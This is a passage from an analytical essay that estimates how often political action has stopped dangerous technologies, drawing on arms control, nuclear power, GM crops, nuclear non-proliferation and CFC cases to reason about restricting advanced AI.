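The broadest class probably includes many products that governments could ban easily because manufacturers had a substitute, so its high success rate gives little reason for optimism about a technology that companies and armies badly want. The narrowest class matches the danger best but contains no completed cases. With no cases, Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both give 50%, which is their starting assumption, so a pessimist can't get one in a thousand from that class either.

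*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the difficulty shrinks for people who make many predictions at once, as an insurer does, although statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) says that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs. For political action, that means asking which differences between technologies change the chance of success. A ban is probably harder to pass when the technology is profitable. Whether the technology is mechanical or biological may not matter once profit and ease of detection are known.

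The historian can also use a broad class as the starting point for a narrow one. If governments stopped 20% of the other profitable technologies, the historian could treat that rate as ten cases with two successes. Adding the eight global bans and their one success gives 3 in 18, or 17%. The historian must judge how many cases the broad class should count for, but with these numbers the estimate will always be between 13% and 20%.

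### Disasters that left no one to record them

The flaw in the Brookhaven safety argument matters here too, because people can only study the history of a world in which they survived. According to Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, this makes the deadliest events look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance P of happening during some past period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. For people who are alive to look back, the chance that it happened is:

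PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is 9%, so survivors would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They were mainly thinking of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

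This effect would make the record of political action look better than it is. Suppose ten civilizations each faced a technology that would kill them unless politics stopped it, and only one succeeded. The survivors' historians would find one danger and one success, although the true success rate was one in ten.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that survivors have to correct for their own survival when they estimate risk from the past record. He imagines Jack, on Earth, and Jill, on Mars, who both use Earth's geological record to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing, but Jill could still have observed it. Jill should clearly trust the observed frequency if the record is long enough. Jack has essentially the same evidence, so Thomas concludes that he should trust it too.

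Thomas's explanation is that two effects cancel out. Given that life survived, any observed number of eruptions implies a true rate higher than the record suggests. But life's long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. He thinks people who worry about the anthropic shadow have noticed only the first effect.

The disagreement would matter a great deal to a civilization that knew it had survived ten technologies, each of which would have killed everyone without political action. If r were 10%, its chance of surviving all ten would have been one in ten billion. On Thomas's view, its survival would be excellent evidence that r is much higher. On the opposing view, its members would learn nothing about r from having survived, because they could not have observed their own extinction.

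Thomas has the better argument, because evidence isn't weaker just because the people who have it couldn't have observed the alternative. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends simple counting, though its author was "extremely uncertain", while *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow against several objections. Estimates of r don't depend much on who is right, because most dangerous technologies in history would have left plenty of survivors to record a failure to stop them. Nobody can point to ten technologies that would certainly have killed everyone.

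### Prevention that looks like a false alarm

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* compares two civilizations, one that deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. If no asteroid comes, the second civilization decides that ignoring them was a good strategy, but if one does, nobody is left to admit the mistake.

Unlike the first civilization, which can see the asteroids it deflects, a government that bans a technology usually can't see the disaster it prevented, and people may conclude that the danger was never real. Sometimes another country provides a comparison. American regulators kept the sedative thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s while doctors in Europe prescribed it to pregnant women, and thousands of children there were born with severe deformities. A disaster that affected the whole world would leave no such comparison. Historians who leave out successes because no disaster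 happened will underestimate r.

They can also make the opposite mistake, counting a restriction on a harmless technology as a success because no disaster followed. This makes their estimate of r too high. The formula from *Anthropic Shadow* shows how common this mistake could be when c, the chance that a catastrophe was coming, replaces P, and r replaces Q. If c is 50% and r is 10%, and the world is still here, there is only a 9% chance that politics saved it and a 91% chance that there was nothing to prevent.

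The failures need the same check. If a technology went ahead and did no harm, governments didn't fail to prevent anything. Counting every unrestrained technology as a failure will make r too low, and is particularly misleading if governments left some of them alone because they correctly judged them safe.

Take a record of 20 feared technologies, of which governments stopped four. The rate depends on how many of the fears were justified:

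| What the historian believes | Successes | Real dangers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 were real dangers | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Three of the four successes were false alarms | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Eight of the 16 failures were harmless | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| Both corrections apply | 1 | 9 | 11% |

When an attempt to restrict a technology failed, it is fairly easy to tell whether the technology was harmless, because people used it and could see what happened. This is much harder to tell when the attempt succeeded, because the restriction kept people from finding out.

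### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by counting past cases, deriving it from a theory, or appealing to personal judgment.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that past cases can't be used to estimate the risk from AI because nothing similar has happened. On this view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance,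 so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, which produces probabilities that the paper calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's good track record wouldn't justify so small a number either. One thought experiment compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score. If someone says 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, almost no realistic track record would reveal the mistake.

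Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the chance of extinction, but much of their argument also applies to the chance that politics prevents it. It applies more strongly to whether a restriction would work than to whether governments would adopt one. Governments have passed laws and signed treaties many times, which gives some basis for estimating whether they will do so again, but nobody has tested a restriction against a superintelligence. The argument also counts against people who dismiss political action because they put its chance of success at "one in a thousand".

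They advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

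Another reader doubted that anyone can define a baseline in which nobody tries to reduce the risk from AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A baseline without political action removes some of this difficulty, because it includes the companies' own safety work. But companies may do some of that work because they expect regulation, and it isn't obvious whether to count that part in the baseline or as an effect of political action.

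Yudkowsky also dislikes it when people exchange probabilities of doom, though many associate the habit with him. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* gives his reasons. He argues that the probability ought to depend on what people do, and that two people can give the same number while holding completely different views of how the world works. He thinks few people have enough training to give a meaningful number, and that trying may distort their thinking. He also says people have come to use the numbers like astrological signs. He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

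His question is useful for finding out what someone thinks would work, but it leaves out how likely any government is to do it. Someone who answers "a permanent worldwide ban" might think it has a 20% chance of adoption, or none. One commenter also asked whose policy he meant, and another asked whether "prevent" means reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

People who have to choose between actions can't avoid making some kind of estimate. One commenter, who works on preventing AI takeover, said he constantly compares the risk under different assumptions about how well companies and governments respond, because he has to decide which situations to prepare for. A donor who supports technical research because politics seems hopeless has also made an estimate, even if she never writes it down.

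She may not need a precise number. If political work is the better choice whenever r exceeds 2%, a range of either 5% to 20% or 0.1% to 1% is enough to decide. With a range of 0.5% to 10%, she would have reason to look for more evidence or divide her money. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends giving ranges and separating the danger of building superintelligence under present conditions from the overall chance of doom.

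### What a useful dataset would record

A historian who wanted to narrow the range would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. In Thomas's example, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. He will find that none of them died young of a heart attack, but he will learn almost nothing about the diet. If he had chosen ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, he would have strong evidence. Searching for "technologies that governments stopped" has the same flaw as searching for centenarians. It would be better to list every technology that prominent scientists described as a grave danger in a given decade, then find out what happened to each.

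The dataset would also need a measure of how much people wanted the technology. The historian could record expected profits, military value and the availability of substitutes, using estimates from the time of the warning. Later figures would be misleading, since a technology that governments banned early never had the chance to make much money. Someone interested in AI could then give more weight to cases with equally strong incentives.

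Severity needs two entries, one for how bad people thought the disaster would be and one for how bad it was or would have been. Political leaders respond to the danger they perceive, so the first helps explain why they did or didn't act. The second helps separate real dangers from false alarms.

The counterfactual is the hardest entry to fill in, and a yes or no would hide most of the uncertainty. Several experts could instead independently estimate the chance that a catastrophe would have happened without the restriction. If their averages for five apparent successes were 90%, 50%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the five would count as 2.2 successes. The historian would have to treat the failures the same way, since the absence of a disaster may only mean that people were lucky.

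Finally, the dataset should include the date of the first serious warning and the date an effective restriction came into force. If half of the successful restrictions took more than 20 years, those cases offer little reassurance to people who expect to have only ten. The rule for what counts as a first warning has to be the same for every case, because historians search much harder for early warnings when they already know that a disaster followed.

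## Collections of technologies that were held back

Several researchers have collected cases of technologies that people could have built or used but didn't. Most searched for cases of restraint, so their collections can show that restraint happens but not how often. The main exception is a table of arms control attempts, including some that failed.

### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then investigate the promising ones. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three of these investigations, and *Incentivized technologies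 not pursued* roughly estimates what the restraint cost in each case.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protests that grew into national movements, and accidents |
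| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during COVID | Ethics boards that had more to fear from approving a bad trial than from blocking a good one |

Solar geoengineering means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more. No large country has done it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose such research, which makes it hard to fund, and campaigners have stopped experiments. In 2021, a Harvard team planned a trial run in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous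 people of the region, objected in an open letter, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the trial on hold.

It is less clear that anyone was strongly tempted. Global warming isn't yet very costly, so governments have had little reason to hurry, and most of the benefit of one country's action would go to the rest of the world. The same doubt applies to challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID vaccines available more than a month earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more as a result. AI Impacts' summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

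Nuclear power is better evidence, because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts' nuclear power case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), contrasts France, which gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, with Italy, which gets none. Italians voted against nuclear power by large majorities in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

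Germany also decided to give up nuclear power after Fukushima. Closing half of its plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power caused an estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year. The lower risk of accidents and reduced waste were worth only about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies almost stopped ordering them. AI Impacts couldn't establish whether opponents of nuclear power had intended this result or whether the regulators had no reason to care whether plants got built.

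AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by generating 20% of its electricity from nuclear power instead of coal. This assumes that nuclear power under better rules would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. The direct saving over natural gas would be marginal, and gas has replaced much of the coal that American plants used to burn. The case study also cites estimates of $29 to $42 per megawatt-hour for large solar farms, while nuclear power might cost $60 even if American companies built as cheaply as South Korean ones. The comparison isn't quite fair because solar farms don't produce power at night, but regulation clearly isn't the only reason companies build so few reactors today.

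These cases show that voters and regulators can stop something useful at great expense, but not that politics averted a catastrophe, because coal kills far more people than nuclear power does. A country could also reject nuclear power without persuading its neighbors to do the same. AI Impacts points out that the risk from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controlling AI as successfully as some countries have controlled nuclear power would not be enough.

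The restraint on nuclear power may not last. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a page that campaigns against new plants, attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI companies' demand for electricity.

### Abandoned projects and successful protests

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes a much wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He includes any promising technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for any reason, and names more than 20 examples from a longer list that he was still compiling. He doesn't give a total or a rate.

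Some of Maas's examples have little to do with danger or politics. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also says that electric cars lost out to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century because buyers considered gasoline cars more masculine. Readers of his essay objected that poor batteries were a much more likely reason.

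Other examples are more relevant to the question. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust over enemy territory. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas sorts the abandoned projects into ten groups and mentions treaties or concern about risk as a reason in only three of them. In the others, he mentions rivalry between officials or a change in funding, or gives no reason.

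Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, but the best-known program ended before the 1976 treaty against using the environment as a weapon. In that program, American aircraft seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon over enemy supply routes. It ended in 1972, shortly after a journalist exposed it. Publicity probably did more than the treaty to end the program, though the treaty may still have kept governments from starting new ones.

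Maas thinks that historians are more likely to undercount restraint than to exaggerate it. Weapons that armies used are better remembered than weapons that were never built, and once a government has abandoned a project, people tend to assume that it would never have worked. He is right that this happens, but someone looking for restraint can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If engineers dropped a project because they thought it was hopeless, and an official also mentioned the danger, the decision can look like a moral choice.

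Another study tried to estimate how much protest had contributed. Its author, who had taken part in protests against AI, looked for campaigns against technologies with strong commercial or military backing. He spent two to four hours on each case, then estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the chance of restraint.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
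|---|---|
| Britain's emissions targets of 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of the Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |

These are estimates of marginal contribution, not of r, and he chose cases in which campaigners got at least some of what they wanted. One reader noticed that he had originally treated each outcome as certain once the protests took place. The outcomes may have been unlikely even with the protests, so the estimates were too high by an unknown amount. He revised his definition, but the figures are still personal judgments made after a few hours of reading.

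Of these cases, the European campaign against genetically modified crops is the best evidence that rich companies can lose. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe. European governments had nevertheless stopped approving new genetically modified crops by 1999, even though no disaster had occurred. But they had no power over farmers elsewhere, and the United States now grows these crops on more than 70 million hectares, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe.

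### A count of arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. An attempt counts as successful if it restrained what states did, even if a few states broke the rules. Scharre and Lamberth describe each outcome in their own words without using a fixed scale, so anyone who wants a success rate has to sort the descriptions into groups. One way to do it is this:

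| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Weapons on the moon, blinding lasers, guns in Japan |
| Generally or largely successful | 8 | Chemical weapons since 1993, land mines since 1997 |
| Mixed, partial or qualified success | 7 | Incendiary weapons, anti-satellite weapons |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on the size of navies from 1922 |
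| Collapsed | 3 | Intermediate-range missiles |
| Unknown | 3 | The ancient Indian rules |

Excluding the three unknown outcomes, the success rate is 22 out of 41, or 54% (95% interval 39% to 68%), if the top two groups count as successes. If only the 14 plain successes count, the rate falls to 34% (22% to 49%). If the mixed outcomes count along with the top two groups, it rises to 71% (56% to 82%).

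The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because they were calculated as if the attempts were independent, and some of them overlap. Poison gas and other chemical weapons appear in at least four attempts, submarines appear in two, and a single treaty on outer space accounts for two of the 14 plain successes.

By the middle definition, the success rate also rose over time, from 5 of the 16 attempts before the end of the Second World War to 17 of the 25 since then. Governments may have become better at writing such agreements. But many of the early ones broke down in a major war, and the great powers haven't fought one another directly since 1945, so nobody knows how many of the later agreements would survive such a war.

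Scharre and Lamberth think a restriction's success depends on how much states want it and on whether it can work. States are more willing to give up a weapon that has little military value or that seems especially cruel. A restriction is more likely to work if the rule is simple and states can follow it, if each state can see what the others are doing, and if only a few have to agree. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference.

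Complete bans on a weapon have usually been more successful than limits on its use. In the early twentieth century, states tried to protect civilians by limiting the use of submarines and bombers. States showed restraint at first, but both limits collapsed in wartime. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles, and Germany got around it in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect a ban on a new technology to last longer if it covers a purpose, such as blinding people with lasers, than if it depends on technical details that may change.

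Most of the obvious successes involved weapons that armies could easily do without. Nobody had much use for weapons on the moon, and an army that is banned from permanently blinding enemy soldiers can still dazzle them with a laser. Guns in Japan are the clearest exception. Japanese armies had tens of thousands of them in the 1590s. The shogun's government, which took power in 1603 after a long period of civil war, moved the gunsmiths to one city, controlled their orders and paid them whether they made guns or not. Production fell to a few hundred guns a year at most in a country with half a million samurai. The policy lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 with far better cannons, but it depended on a single government with no serious rivals.

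Shulman saw little military value in chemical weapons, but Scharre and Lamberth think they have some, because the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Scharre and Lamberth attribute countries' restraint in using them largely to fear of retaliation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond in kind. Fear of retaliation would be much less effective at restraining a country that expected a new technology to give it a permanent victory.

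The 54% success rate can't serve as an estimate of r, because Scharre and Lamberth's table contains almost no restrictions that governments discussed but never adopted. They call arms control the exception and say states usually compete without limits. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and some of those meetings produced no agreement. The success rate is therefore much closer to efficacy than to the prevention probability.

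With a 54% chance that a restriction works once adopted, r could be one in a thousand only if the chance of adoption were about 0.2%. But the table's standard of success is too low for a technology that could kill everyone. The table describes the 1972 ban on biological weapons as generally successful, with some exceptions, and one exception was the enormous secret Soviet program. A single exception of that size could be fatal under a ban on superintelligence.

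### Whether bans can last

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes that bans only postpone a technology. He looked for every case in the past thousand years in which a nation, culture or religious group had officially prohibited a specific technology, and found about 40. A few of the bans lasted centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships for exploration, but he found that bans have become shorter as technology has changed faster. He also argues that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another and eventually return.

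The trend towards shorter bans may be an artifact of his method, because his chart includes only bans that have ended. It leaves out the current bans on nuclear power in Austria, Denmark and Ireland, for example. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. By 2010, all the bans from 1800 would have ended, after an average of 55 years. Of the bans from 1990, only the short ones would have ended, so their average would be 10 years. The chart would show a steep decline even though bans lasted just as long as before.

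Kelly's count of forty bans in a thousand years is probably also too low, since Scharre and Lamberth found about as many attempted bans on weapons alone. Researchers also disagree about individual cases. Kelly says Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Scharre and Lamberth put the period at 250 years and say Japan never formally outlawed them. The rarity of bans is little evidence of how well they work, and Kelly acknowledges that it is much harder to say whether they were effective while they lasted.

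His point about other countries is stronger, and genetically modified crops and nuclear power both support it. Heninger answers in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that inventing a technology is much harder than copying it. Most of an industry's innovation happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys such a center, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Countries that still build nuclear plants use designs from before 1970, and Heninger thinks American regulation is a large part of the reason. On this view, a few governments could slow a technology everywhere if they acted before anyone had finished developing it.

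Heninger is replying to people who think that only a worldwide police state could stop AI for long. Ordinary regulation was enough to prevent almost all new reactor construction in the United States for 45 years after 1978, though someone who heard in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a war or a dictatorship. He says that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, so we can infer little from it about whether a ban could last a thousand. He also accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that a finished system is easy to copy.

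His list of stopped technologies also has weak entries. For example, he notes that nobody has cloned their best soldiers, but a clone would take about 18 years to grow up, and he gives no evidence that any army wanted one.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made a similar case in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators prohibited human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about half a million people a year. This example shows that regulators can hold back a technology for decades even if it would greatly benefit the world, but it doesn't show that they could hold back one that the world's richest companies wanted to sell.

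### Why these lists don't give a value for r

A list of successes without a matching list of failures can't provide a rate, but it can make very low rates implausible, because a rate of one in a thousand requires 999 failures for every success. Kelly's collection is a useful test because he doubts that bans work. If only one of his 40 bans had achieved its purpose, the rate would be 2.5%. His collection includes only adopted bans, and nobody knows how many campaigns failed before adoption, but it would take 960 such failures to bring the rate down to 0.1%.

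A pessimist can reply that most of these technologies are nothing like superintelligence. A close match would be a technology that the people able to build it strongly wanted, that political action stopped, and that nobody went on to develop. The best-documented cases each lack at least one of these features.

| Case | Did those who could build it badly want it? | Did political action hold it back? | Did it stop everywhere? |
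|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Partly; much of the benefit was public | Yes, through referendums | No |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Partly | Yes, though cost matters more now | No |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guns in Japan | Yes, at least until the civil wars ended | Yes | No |
| Solar geoengineering | Probably not yet | Partly; scientists' own opposition mattered too | Almost |
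| COVID challenge trials | Unclear | Yes, through ethics rules | Until regulators had approved several vaccines |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | Yes, so far |

These collections show that governments sometimes hold back a technology that somebody wants, and Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is enough to show this by itself. They also suggest that the chance of restrictions being adopted, at least at the national level, is not extremely low, because voters and regulators have accepted large losses to avoid dangers that were much smaller than they feared.

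The collections contain no clear example of a worldwide ban on a technology that companies and armies both badly wanted. But there have been far too few attempts for this to justify an r of one in a thousand. Anyone who argues for an r that low needs a reason other than the number of past failures, such as the size of the profits or the difficulty of inspection.

### Mirror bacteria

Researchers could avoid choosing cases by their outcome if they picked some now and followed them. Mirror bacteria are a good candidate. Many biological molecules could exist in either a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then spread and kill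 on an enormous scale. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support the work.

The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make a mirror bacterium, so in 2026 it is too early to count the case as a success or a failure. The date of the first prominent warning is already known, and researchers could record now how much people expect to gain from mirror bacteria. The commercial incentive to make them seems fairly weak, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell.

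If scientists lose interest or decide among themselves not to continue, nobody will have tested political action. Laws that stopped a laboratory with the money and skill to go ahead would be much better evidence that r isn't tiny. But if a laboratory made the bacteria in a country without such laws, that would count as a failure even if every other country had banned them.

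## Nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and pandemic research

People who argue about whether governments can control a dangerous technology usually cite the same few examples. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and almost eliminated the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But after COVID, they spent years doing very little about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. To compare these cases, we need to know how grave each danger was, what would have happened without political action, what measures governments adopted, and how much difference those measures made.

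### Nuclear weapons

A large nuclear war could kill most of the people alive today. In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia would block so much sunlight that more than five billion people could starve. Each time another country acquires nuclear weapons, more disputes could lead to nuclear war, though most of those wars would be smaller.

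In March 1963, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful." By the end of 1975, only three more countries had joined the four. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel almost certainly had one by the late 1960s, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons later, but South Africa dismantled its bombs, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

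Kennedy's forecast is a rough estimate of what might have happened if political action had failed. It may have been too high, because emphasizing the danger could help him win support for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. A month earlier, a secret Defense Department memo had named eight countries that would probably be able to build nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India and Israel went on to build them, while Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. The list is better evidence than a collection of famous successes because officials chose the countries before anyone knew the outcome. But some of the countries that could build a bomb may never have wanted one.

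The main restriction governments adopted was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the recognized nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

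For the first two decades, inspectors mostly checked the material governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program while a member of the treaty. In 1997, the agency responded with a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples there, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

About 30 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. The others stopped for various reasons, and political action was clearly decisive in only a few cases.

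South Korea is one of those few. It started a secret program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. American officials threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Taiwan is another. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States, which then forced Taiwan to shut down its program.

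Alliances also kept some countries from starting weapons programmes. West Germany and Japan had the money and the engineers, but the United States had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise was mainly about deterring the Soviet Union, so only part of its effect on proliferation should count towards r. Cost mattered in Sweden, where a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces without clearly making the country safer. Luck played a part in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb within a few years if he hadn't invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes statistically, with mixed results.

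Even a skeptical count gives a fairly high success rate. If South Korea and Taiwan are the only successes, and the six countries that built bombs after Kennedy's warning are all failures, governments succeeded in two of eight cases, or 25%.

That is the rate for stopping one country, though. The world survived six failures of non-proliferation because a new nuclear power doesn't automatically cause a nuclear war, but a ban on superintelligence might have to stop every country. If eight countries each had an independent 25% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of them would be about 1 in 65,000. At 90% each, it would still be only 43%. The cases wouldn't be independent, because a strong treaty would hold back all eight together, but the number of countries able to build the technology still matters a great deal.

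Yudkowsky gives other reasons why nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI would be. Few countries could enrich uranium, and the great powers had no interest in helping others do so. Nuclear bombs also didn't make money for their owners, and everybody knew what would set one off. He thinks an AI system might become more profitable as its owners make it more powerful, until it passes a threshold that nobody can locate in advance and kills everyone.

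On the other hand, the military incentive to build nuclear weapons was enormous. Most of the countries that could have built them chose not to, even though this meant relying on inspectors and allies for their survival.

Non-proliferation is also only part of preventing nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but not only because of political action. In 1983, a Soviet computer system showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have launched their own missiles.

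Arms control has weakened in recent years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but China is rapidly building more. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty couldn't agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. The number of nuclear powers hasn't risen since North Korea's first test in 2006, but the agreements that helped keep it low are under strain.

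### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy it. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, nontoxic and very stable. That stability let them last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

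The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Other uses soon made worldwide production grow again. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third.

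In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the science became clearer, governments tightened the rules, and rich countries had to stop almost all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The agreement also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

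Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the agreement in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* They used a model that calculates atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds together, and assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The ozone hole over Antarctica lasted all year. In the 2050s, the lower part of the ozone layer over the tropics also collapsed, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during northern summers.

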